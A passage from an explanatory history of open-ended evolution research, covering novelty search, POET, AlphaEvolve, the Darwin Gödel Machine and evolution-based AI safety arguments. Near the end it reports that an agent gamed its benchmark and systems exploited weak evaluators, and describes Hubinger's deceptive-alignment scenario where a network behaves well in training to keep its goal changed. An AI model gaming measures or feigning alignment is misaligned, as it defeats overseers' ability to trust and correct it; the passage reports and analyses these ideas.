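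Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and adjusted the threshold for entering the archive during the search. They lowered it by 5% if 2,500 consecutive robots added nothing to the archive, and raised it by 20% if more than four of them were added. The archive discourages the population from returning to places it has already explored. The computer also checks whether each robot has reached the exit, but uses the result only to determine when to stop.

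Lehman and Stanley gave two reasons why such a search often does not wander for ever, though in principle it could. First, vast numbers of different neural networks make a robot stop in the same place, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Second, they evolved the networks with NEAT, a method Stanley had helped to develop, which starts with very small networks and gradually adds connections. Simple behaviours therefore come first, and once the population has tried them, only more complicated ones are new.

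### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on robots in two mazes. They compared it with selecting robots at random and with selecting them by an ordinary score, 300 minus the robot's final distance from the exit. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the exit. Both mazes had dead ends close to the exit, and in the harder one a robot had to pass through places with much lower scores to get out. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

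| What the computer selected for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the hard maze, goal-based search did no better than chance. In the medium maze it always succeeded eventually, but it needed an average of 56,334 robots, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. The two methods used the same networks, mutations and settings, so the difference came from what they rewarded.

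The 2011 paper added a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to walk without falling. The only input to its network was whether each foot was touching the ground. Robots selected for moving in new ways travelled an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best robot selected for distance.

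Lehman and Stanley had designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the result does not mean that novelty is generally a better guide than a goal. When they removed two of the maze's outer walls, a robot could earn novelty by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs. Goal-based search succeeded in two, which is not a significant difference. In a later test on 360 randomly generated mazes, novelty search again solved the most, but it too succeeded less often as the route to the exit grew longer.

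### Guidance hidden in the measure of behaviour

Novelty search can be criticised for relying on the experimenter's choice of what counts as new. Its users wanted a robot to reach a certain place, and they rewarded robots for reaching new places. If they had rewarded new patterns of wheel speed, the robots might have spent the run spinning in new ways. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, agreed that choosing the measure takes prior knowledge of which features of behaviour matter, but pointed out that the experimenter need not know how they matter. Someone who knows that position is important can use novelty search without knowing the way through the maze, whereas repairing a deceptive score requires knowing roughly where the route goes.

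Lehman and Stanley tested how much novelty search depended on the way a robot's behaviour was measured. In one version they recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run. This made the space of possible behaviours far larger, but novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly. In another, they laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tested 24 grids, and only four of the 960 runs failed to find a solution within the limit of 500,000 robots. Performance suffered noticeably only with the two coarsest grids, which had four and 16 squares.

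They then used the goal-based score itself to describe behaviour, so a robot was novel if its score was unusual. This version solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the exit, so the search ignored many useful positions because their scores were not new. Kistemaker and Whiteson proposed, as a general explanation, that a measure works well when it groups together candidates whose descendants have similar prospects.

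These tests show that novelty search does not need a finely tuned measure, but nearly all the measures tested were still based on where the robot went, so the objection that somebody had to choose position still stands. In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen tried to remove that choice. They recorded which action a robot took in each situation its sensors could detect, and used a set of training mazes to find which of these habits best distinguished successful robots. On new mazes, the learned measure did better than both final position and the goal-based score, and its advantage grew as the mazes got harder. Relying on earlier successes instead of an expert's judgement is an improvement when there are many similar tasks to learn from, but it does not help with a task that nobody has solved.

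### The best of every kind

Novelty search does not reward improvements to a behaviour it has already found. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, combines the search for variety with a score for quality. The experimenter picks a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell stores the best candidate found so far with those features. The computer repeatedly picks a stored candidate, mutates it, tests it and works out which cell it belongs in. It stores the new candidate if the cell is empty or if the new candidate scores higher than the one already there.

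The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows came from this algorithm. The algorithm's grid had one feature per foot and five levels for each, which made 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. A slow but unusual gait could survive because it competed only with similar gaits. Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues then used the whole collection of gaits to help a damaged robot, which could try different ones until it found one that still worked.

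### Making new problems

In *Open-endedness*, an essay for a general technical audience, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) called open-endedness a grand challenge that almost nobody had heard of. They thought the simulated ecosystems of artificial life had made the subject look too narrow, as if researchers only wanted to copy a small piece of Earth. They wanted an algorithm that could keep inventing in any field, including music, architecture and medicine. They also suggested that open-endedness might be a path to artificial general intelligence, since evolution had produced human intelligence.

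Stanley and colleagues acknowledged that novelty search and MAP-Elites stop producing anything interesting within days, because there are only so many sensible ways to walk or places to go in a maze. Evolution on Earth, by contrast, also creates new problems. Trees, for example, evolved as one way to survive, and their leaves then made it possible to live as a giraffe. They concluded that the most powerful open-ended system would have to produce new challenges along with new solutions.

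Jonathan Brant and Stanley had just built a simple system of this kind, in which mazes and maze-solving robots evolve together. When a robot solves a maze, both become eligible to reproduce. The mazes grew more complex, and the robots continued to solve them. The essay speculates that with enough computing power the system might, after a billion years, contain mazes the size of the solar system. It leaves open whether this would count as open-endedness in the fullest sense. There is a good case that it would not, because the robots would still only be solving mazes.

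### POET

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, applied the idea to walking. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley published it in 2019 while working at Uber. It keeps a population of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a two-legged walker that trains on it. The first course is nearly flat. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It trains every walker on its own course for a while.
2. It copies some of the courses whose walkers are doing well and changes the copies slightly, for example by adding a wider gap, a taller stump or rougher ground.
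3. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the walkers it already has. Of those left, it prefers the ones least like earlier courses.
4. From time to time it tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
5. When there are too many pairs, it removes the oldest.

The filter in the third step keeps each challenge within reach. It derives from the minimal criterion that Soros and Stanley proposed for open-ended evolution and that Soros tested in Chromaria. The transfers in the fourth step let a walker benefit from skills learned elsewhere. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling on one knee. A copy was transferred to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When the upright walker was transferred back to the flat course, it was faster than the original and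 replaced it.

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch, directly on difficult courses that POET had produced and solved, and the new walkers failed. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, cite this as evidence for stepping stones, intermediate achievements that lead to a solution without resembling it. However, the comparison is one-sided because it used courses that POET had already solved. It shows that the indirect route mattered for those courses, but not that POET could solve a difficult course that someone else chose. The courses also vary in only a few ways, so Hughes and colleagues think POET will stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross every possible terrain.

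Clune set out a larger programme the same year. He contrasted the usual approach to AI, in which people invent the parts of an intelligent system and then try to fit them together, with an "AI-generating algorithm" that would discover the parts itself. The programme has three pillars:

- The first is to search automatically for the architecture of the neural network, meaning how its units connect.
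- The second is to search for the learning algorithm.
- The third is to generate the environments in which the system learns.

POET is an early attempt at the third. The second resembles Ackley and Littman's simulated world, where evolution shaped the signal that agents learned from. Clune argues for the programme on the grounds that evolution on Earth did all of this without a designer. That proves it is possible, but gives little idea of the resources needed, because evolution took place across a whole planet over billions of years.

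### From artificial life to the AI laboratories

Several researchers moved between the two fields. Clune earned his doctorate at Michigan State University, where Ofria and Lenski worked with Avida. Stanley co-founded the start-up Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in December 2016 and made the core of its AI laboratory. Lehman and Clune also worked there. Stanley and Clune moved to OpenAI in 2020, where Stanley led a team on open-endedness. Lehman also worked at OpenAI, and Clune later became an adviser to Google DeepMind.

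Hughes and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind also drew on artificial life research in a 2024 paper. They write that the term "open-endedness" came from the artificial life community, and they cite Bedau's activity statistics, Dolson's alternative measures, Taylor's requirements and the conditions of Soros and Stanley. They also say that Lehman and Stanley's argument for novelty inspired their definition of open-endedness.

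Open-ended learning also draws on ideas from outside artificial life. In 1959 Arthur Samuel had a program learn draughts by playing against itself, and in 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for curiosity. Both ideas were already established in machine learning when Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search, and they noted its similarity to curiosity themselves. The goal of creating a process that never finishes came from artificial life, as did several of the researchers who pursued it.

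### A definition based on an observer

Hughes and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to any system, whether or not it evolves. A system produces a series of artifacts, which might be organisms, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer watches the series and learns to predict it. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

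- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the first condition. The observer can learn the overall distribution of the dots, but later frames are no harder to predict than the next one. A television that someone keeps switching to new channels, each with a pattern unrelated to the earlier ones, fails the second condition. Each switch may surprise the observer, but watching the old channels does not help to predict the new one.

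Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. The designs are new to a mouse, but it can't learn from them. An engineering student finds them both new and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight may find nothing new in them. The observer may also have limited time to watch, so a system can be open-ended for a month or a year but not forever.

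The second condition is very strict, since one unhelpful artifact breaks it. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, which requires only that more experience be unlikely to make predictions worse.

The definition is also too broad. A point that moves one step left or right along an endless line, choosing at random each time, meets both conditions but never does anything interesting. The best guess for its future position is its current one, and the expected squared error of that guess equals the number of steps ahead. After 10 steps, the expected squared error is 10 for step 20 and 20 for step 30, so later positions are always harder to predict. After 15 steps, the error for step 20 has fallen to 5, so more experience always improves the prediction.

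Hughes and colleagues have a possible answer, because they let the observer decide which features are worth predicting, and few people would care about the position of a random point. But then what counts as interesting depends on the choice of error measure, just as it depends on the choice of behaviour measure in novelty search. Hintze's model, whose agents took ever more complicated walks, had already shown the same weakness in the definitions used in artificial life.

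### How the new definition differs from the old ones

Activity statistics require a population that reproduces, and they are meant to detect usefulness to the organisms themselves. Hughes and colleagues instead define open-endedness by what an outside observer can learn, so their definition requires neither reproduction nor usefulness to the organisms.

This definition includes systems that artificial life researchers would not have considered, such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. As it trained, AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people who studied its games played better against it. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended, though only within Go. It would probably fail Taylor's test, which requires discoveries that make new kinds of things possible, because AlphaGo could only play Go.

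Hughes and colleagues see their conditions as a generalisation of those that Soros and Stanley proposed. For example, they compare learnability with the rule that an organism must meet a minimal criterion before it reproduces. The two are only loosely alike, because a minimal criterion removes organisms that cannot do something, such as find a matching place to settle, while learnability concerns whether an observer can predict what comes next. An organism could easily meet the minimal criterion without satisfying learnability.

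The new definition is closest to a 2017 suggestion by Stanley and colleagues that researchers might have to accept some subjectivity in judging innovation. They pointed out that bicycle gears are an innovation only where there are hills and people who want to climb them. Hughes and colleagues make the subjective part explicit. Once researchers have specified the observer and the error measure, they can test a claim that a system is open-ended by experiment, for instance by asking people to predict what the system will do next.

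Machine learning systems still reach a plateau, as Tierra did. AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, and the training program kept choosing the tasks from which the agent could learn most. AdA kept gaining new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network, and they call AdA open-ended with a time horizon of about one month. By the same standard, Tierra could count as open-ended until its parasites and cheats stopped changing.

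Hughes and colleagues argued that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended. Such a model learns from a fixed collection of text, so an observer who had learned the same text would eventually find nothing new in its output. They also cited the models' poor results on planning tasks. Those results quickly became outdated, and the argument about fixed text applies less well to later models, which also learn by trying to solve problems and finding out whether they have succeeded.

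They nevertheless thought language models could supply what open-ended systems had always lacked, a way to judge what people would find interesting. Lehman and Stanley had noticed in 2011 that novelty search could go on forever finding robots that stopped at slightly different points in a maze, differences no human observer would care about. A model trained on human writing has learned something about people's interests, so it could suggest sensible changes and help choose which results to develop.

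## Evolution with language models

Hughes and colleagues hoped that language models would help judge what people find interesting. Other researchers had already used the models to write the mutations in evolution.

Random mutation was a problem for the designers of digital organisms because almost any random change breaks an ordinary program. Ray invented a machine language for Tierra to reduce this brittleness, and Avida's builders made every sequence of instructions a valid program. In genetic programming, which evolves programs to solve problems, researchers choose in advance which functions and variables evolution may use. These choices make mutants more likely to work but restrict what can evolve. A language model trained on code can change a program in a common language such as Python and usually leave it working, so evolution no longer needs a specially designed language.

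### Edits instead of random changes

Lehman, Jain and colleagues, including Stanley, argued for this kind of mutation in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). Nearly all of them worked at OpenAI. They used a model trained on programmers' saved changes from the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short message describing the change. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model predicts the change a programmer would have made.

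The researchers first compared this model with random mutation at repairing a program that was supposed to add four bits and return the remainder after division by two. They put up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and a division by three instead of two), and a single mutation had to fix them all. If a random mutation has a 1 in 100 chance of fixing any one bug, it has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of fixing five at once. In the experiment, random mutation never fixed all five bugs in 100,000 attempts, but the model could.

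Evolution without language models has trouble finding changes that help only in combination. In Avida, populations rewarded only for performing the "equals" operation never evolved it, because the intermediate steps earned no reward. A language model can find some of these combinations because it can make several coordinated changes at once. However, the repair task suited the model, since programmers often misname variables and correct them, so it is a poor test of whether the model can find useful changes that no programmer would think of.

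In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that describe two-dimensional robots made of weights and springs. MAP-Elites kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass, in a grid of 1,728 cells (12 × 12 × 12). The model had not been trained on programs of this kind, and each run began with one simple program written by hand. After about a million mutations, runs from nearly all the starting programs had filled most of the grid. Unlike random bit flips, the model could also improve with experience. After the researchers trained it further on the changes that MAP-Elites had accepted, it produced much better mutations.

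### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced in May 2025. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a fitness function under another name. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some of the better programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, together with the user's description and advice.
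2. Language models propose changes to the code. A fast, cheap model supplies many ideas, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best new programs go into the database, where they can become parents.

The database preserves variety instead of keeping only the top scorers. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it does this with MAP-Elites or with "islands", which are populations that evolve partly in isolation.

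A call to a language model takes far more computation than a random mutation, so AlphaEvolve has to get more out of each call. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually had it evolve programs that search for a solution, instead of programs that state one. Each search program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score was the quality of the best object it found. A single call to the model could therefore lead to a fast search through millions of candidates.

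AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. The ordinary method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search procedure that found a method with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows with size, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be divided this way five times, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

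Mathematicians have since improved on the result. Soon after AlphaEvolve's method appeared, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published an equivalent one that avoids complex numbers, as they mention in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026). They also note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024, although his method needed complex numbers. Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, because these methods also need many additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the additions and other minor operations from 315 to 204.

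Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%.

### What the user contributes

AlphaEvolve's results depend heavily on what people tell it. Georgiev and colleagues, who included the mathematician Terence Tao, asked it for small Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only about q log q of the q² points in a plane. The researchers ran it again and told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without saying how to construct one. It quickly made large gains and eventually found several such sets. When q is about 10,000, the hint raised the number of points left out from roughly 90,000 to a million, ignoring constant factors.

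Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve found that experts in a problem always got better results than other users. Setting up a problem took them only a few hours, but they were working on questions with a natural score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. As in earlier digital evolution, a badly chosen evaluator could reward invalid solutions. For example, when an evaluator checked a condition only at sample points, AlphaEvolve could find "solutions" that broke the condition between them.

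Google now uses AlphaEvolve routinely. One of its scheduling rules recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a regular tool for designing AI chips. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google's cloud customers in December 2025. Zhong (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT168, reported that any of those customers could use it by late July 2026. Among similar systems available outside Google, the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

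### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that its users give it. It has also cut the training time of the language models it runs on by 1% by speeding up part of the process, but it does not rewrite itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code, but only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible for practical AI systems.

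Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Clune was one of the senior authors, and the paper cites novelty search and POET among its inspirations. The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. Evolution acts on the surrounding code, in repeated rounds:

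1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent examines the record of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

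After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the first one:

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench (changes to existing Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark. During the run, Zhang and colleagues saved money by testing agents on only 50 of its tasks, where the best agent scored 38.0%. The first agent scored about the same on those 50 tasks as on the full benchmark, so they were not unusually easy for it. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. The SWE-bench result also comes from a subset of tasks, so it may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

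The gains were not just luck. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark that was not used in its evolution. With a newer language model, the same agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with that model. A human engineer might have made the same improvements. For example, the agent could replace a particular piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and it made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

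Two comparisons tested the main parts of the design. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements in coding could not lead to better self-modification. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other removed the archive and built each round on the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The complete system outperformed both versions on both benchmarks.

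The archive matters because a good agent can descend from agents that score lower than their parents. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in score, much as a harmful mutation preceded "equals" in Avida. The drops alone cannot establish that the lower-scoring ancestors were necessary.

In a separate experiment, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents raised its score by gaming the measure instead of solving the underlying problem.

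### Successors

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants. This addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose design relied on the assumption that an agent that does well on coding tests will also be good at improving itself. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so it does not need a separate period of evolution.

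The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its archive, its rule for choosing parents, or the procedure by which its agents modified themselves. In a 2026 system called Hyperagents, that procedure can also be modified. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this work back to artificial life and calls the result "fully open-ended". This overstates the result. Making the procedure editable removes one limit that people had imposed, but a system that measures its success on a given set of tasks has nothing more to gain once it has mastered them.

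### Language models in artificial life

Artificial life researchers have mostly found interesting simulations by trying one set of rules after another and watching what happened. ASAL, introduced in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), automates the watching with a vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text. The model turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when the phrase describes the image. ASAL uses them to search in three ways:

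- It can adjust a simulation until its images match a phrase the researcher has written.
- It can look for a simulation that keeps producing images unlike its earlier ones.
- It can collect simulations that look as different from one another as possible.

ASAL worked in several kinds of simulated world, including Reynolds's boids and Lenia, a continuous form of cellular automata whose patterns move like microbes. It found previously unseen forms in both, as well as cellular automata that kept producing new patterns.

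ASAL lets a researcher examine far more worlds, but the model evaluates only images. A search for lifelike images selects for the accidental likeness that Jack Cowan warned about, whether or not anything in the simulation reproduces or adapts. The researcher also has to supply the phrases in the first kind of search. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having a second model propose each new target, to try to keep Lenia producing novelty.

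*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) returns to Core War, the game that Rasmussen adapted in 1990, in which each program tries to be the last one running. A language model writes and revises the programs, which do not depend on random changes or on copying themselves as Rasmussen's did. In every round, the system evolves a new program to beat all the earlier ones. The name refers to the idea in biology that a species must keep evolving just to keep up with its rivals.

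Opponents get harder to beat without anyone writing harder tests, as in Danny Hillis's experiment with sorting programs. The evolved programs became robust against a wide range of opponents. But separate runs converged on similar behaviour, whereas repeated runs of Tierra and Cosmos had diverged. There may be only a few good general strategies in Core War, or the runs may have converged because the same language model wrote all the programs. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the experiment with unrelated models. In either case, an arms race can keep producing stronger programs without producing many new kinds.

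### Human scores and human data

AlphaEvolve is not open-ended in the sense that artificial life researchers intended. Like Jefferson's ants in their maze, its programs evolve towards a higher score, and the search is finished when the score can't be improved. The Darwin Gödel Machine explores more widely, but its agents can't score above 100% on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, much as POET's obstacle courses did.

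Lehman and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that better mutations would not be enough for open-ended evolution. They distinguished weak open-endedness, in which discoveries continue for a while and then level off, from strong open-endedness, in which they never level off, and said that no algorithm came close to the strong kind. They thought it also required a world that its inhabitants could change with lasting inventions. The invention of the door, for example, made it possible to invent the key, which in turn made it possible to invent the lock pick. They suggested that agents' inventions could be programs, because there is no limit to how complex a program can be. Their experiment did not test this idea, because its robots only had to cross the ground.

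The other worry is that a model trained on human writing can only recombine what people already know. Georgiev and colleagues came close to this view in 2025. They thought AlphaEvolve was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new insight.

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs and checks them by computer, has since solved nine open problems, as Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Training on human writing therefore does not stop a system from reaching new results, although a new proof may still combine known ideas. Checking each step of a proof this way also gives mathematics unusually clear feedback, but nobody can check by machine whether research has answered an interesting question.

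People had posed these problems, some of them decades earlier, so none of this tested open-endedness. An open-ended system would also have to find new problems worth solving. For now, that happens most clearly when people and models work together. AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used surfaces so complicated that another AI system struggled to analyse them. The mathematicians simplified the surfaces by hand, added ideas from probability and found a better construction, which became the subject of a new paper by Tao.

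## Evolution in the arguments of AI safety

AI safety researchers have used evolution to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous even if its makers mean well. In one argument, human evolution is a training process that produced minds with goals of their own. In another, natural selection will act on AI systems in the market, as companies and users copy some and abandon others. Artificial life researchers had studied both processes inside computers, but these arguments drew mostly on biology.

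### Ray's essay on the Extropians list

Artificial life research reached the circles in which AI safety began. On 4 September 1996 Eugene Leitl posted the first part of Ray's essay *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (Ray, 1995) to the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed AI, nanotechnology, cryonics and similar subjects. Ray pictures evolution as a cloud of programs that spreads through the space of all possible programs and drifts towards those that copy themselves best. He thought that digital evolution might eventually produce intelligent beings so alien that people would have trouble recognizing them. Leitl recommended the essay but found "some amount of muddled thinkin'" in it.

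Members of the extropians mailing list included Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Wei Dai, who all later wrote about the future of AI, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The passage doesn't say when they joined. The original archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over eight years. Leitl's message therefore shows that Ray's ideas circulated in this community, but not that any of these four read them or were influenced by them.

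Eric Drexler is a firmer link between artificial life research and AI safety. He spoke at the 1987 artificial life workshop, belonged to the Extropians list, and supplied a line of praise for Yudkowsky's first long work on AI safety. But his workshop talk was about molecular machines, so even this connection doesn't show that ideas about digital evolution passed from one field to the other.

### Yudkowsky's evolved chess player

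In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked how to build an AI that would stay benevolent, or "Friendly", while it improved itself. He included a section on evolution because the method was popular with academics and he feared that a well-funded project might try it.

In Yudkowsky's main example, someone makes many copies of an AI, mutates them at random and tests them by having them play chess. The winners supply the next generation. A mutation that damages an ability chess doesn't require leaves the score unchanged, or even raises it by freeing resources for chess. Nothing in this process protects an ability that will matter only later. If the original AI cared about people, its descendants would probably lose that concern. Yudkowsky thought that a computer performing 10²⁵ operations per second might evolve a superintelligence this way, but that the superintelligence would probably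 not be Friendly.

He rejected the common assumption that an evolved AI must want to survive and reproduce. The chess programs face no threat except losing, so they would evolve to protect their pawns, not their own memory. A desire to reproduce would add nothing, because they can reproduce only by winning. If the first program valued chess only as a means to reproduction, its descendants would come to want just to win. Ackley and Littman's agents had likewise evolved to value food without any concept of descendants.

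In Tierra, a program had to get itself copied to persist, whereas the experimenter does all the copying for the chess programs. This difference later became central to the dispute over whether selection will make commercial AI selfish.

Yudkowsky concluded that undirected evolution was unsafe, and he could think of no way to make it acceptably safe. He thought directed evolution might work if the tests covered Friendliness in many situations and the designers shielded the AI's goals from mutation. An AI could also screen each of its mutated offspring, first with a tenth of its capacity and then with all of it. The project would stop if the second check ever caught a harmful change that the first had missed. He expected about a thousand such catches before a harmful change got past both checks.

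Ofria's experiment in Avida is a reason to doubt that estimate, because his organisms evolved ways around a screen that tested every mutant. If two checks shared a weakness, a mutant that exploited it would pass both. But Ofria's screen measured only how fast a mutant copied itself, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would examine the changed code and predict its effects, and that kind of check would be harder to evade.

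Yudkowsky also thought evolution was inefficient. If an AI has 1,000 units of computation and needs 10 to test a design, it can spend 990 units thinking of one excellent change, spend 90 on each of ten changes, or test 100 blind mutations. He expected more thought per attempt to work better in nearly every case, and doubted that a mature AI would use evolution for "anything bigger than a quicksort", a short sorting routine. AlphaEvolve has since produced a scheduling rule for Google's computers worldwide, so that estimate was too low. But its mutations come from language models, which supports his broader claim that intelligent changes are better than blind ones.

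Neither the section on evolution nor the book's reference list mentions any artificial life work. The biology comes from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. Yudkowsky's example of a program that subverted its own goals was Eurisko, an AI system that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule earned nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture, and Lenat stopped it by sealing off a small part of the code. Yudkowsky considered this "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". Eurisko's rule resembles the digital organisms that exploited their tests, but it came from symbolic AI, the tradition that Langton had defined artificial life in opposition to.

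In a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky criticized the use of "emergence", a favourite word of artificial life researchers. He argued that "intelligence emerges from neurons" explains nothing, because one could say the same about any behaviour, so the statement predicts none in particular. He suggested replacing "emergence" with "magic" and asking whether the sentence became less informative.

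This criticism of the slogan is fair, but it does not apply to the field's best work. Reynolds gave the rules that made his boids flock, and Ray traced a parasite to a single flipped bit. Both explanations work without the word "emergent". The criticism applies better to Farmer and Belin's unexplained hope that great intelligence would bring enlightened behaviour.

### Human evolution as a model of training

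In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to make a more specific argument about neural networks trained by gradient descent. In this method, a computer measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, and adjusts all the connections to reduce it. Repeating this many times produces a network that performs well without anyone specifying how it should do so.

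The argument has four steps:

1. Training searches for a network that scores well on an objective chosen by the developers.
2. On varied tasks, a network that compares possible plans may score better than one with a fixed set of responses.
3. A network that compares plans needs some internal standard for ranking them. Training affects this standard only through the network's behaviour on the training examples, so many different standards could earn the same score.
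4. If the network then meets a situation in which its standard and the developers' objective disagree, it may skilfully pursue the wrong one.

Inner misalignment occurs when a network learns a goal that differs from its training objective. In the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues most, the network also understands that it is in training. It then behaves as its developers want so that they won't change its goal, and stops when it no longer has to.

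Human evolution was the main illustration in these arguments. Natural selection favoured people who left many surviving relatives, and in the process produced brains that can plan. But people plan for other things, such as good food, company and comfort, and many use contraception. The things they want helped their ancestors to reproduce, and people still want them where they no longer have that effect.

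"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Hubinger and colleagues, uses human evolution as an example. It shows that a search process can produce a capable planner whose goals differ from what the process selected for. The example is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case and nobody supervised the process.

### What gradient training can shape directly

Critics doubt that human evolution is a good guide to how neural networks will behave. Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that evolution was a poor analogy for how people would build advanced AI, and Quintin Pope made a similar objection in 2023. Genes cannot specify a brain's goals connection by connection, because the human genome holds about 6 billion bits and a brain has around 10¹⁴ connections, more than 16,000 per bit. Genes instead build a learner with some crude signals, such as pain and sweetness, and the person's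 values develop during life. Selection then acts only on how many descendants that person leaves.

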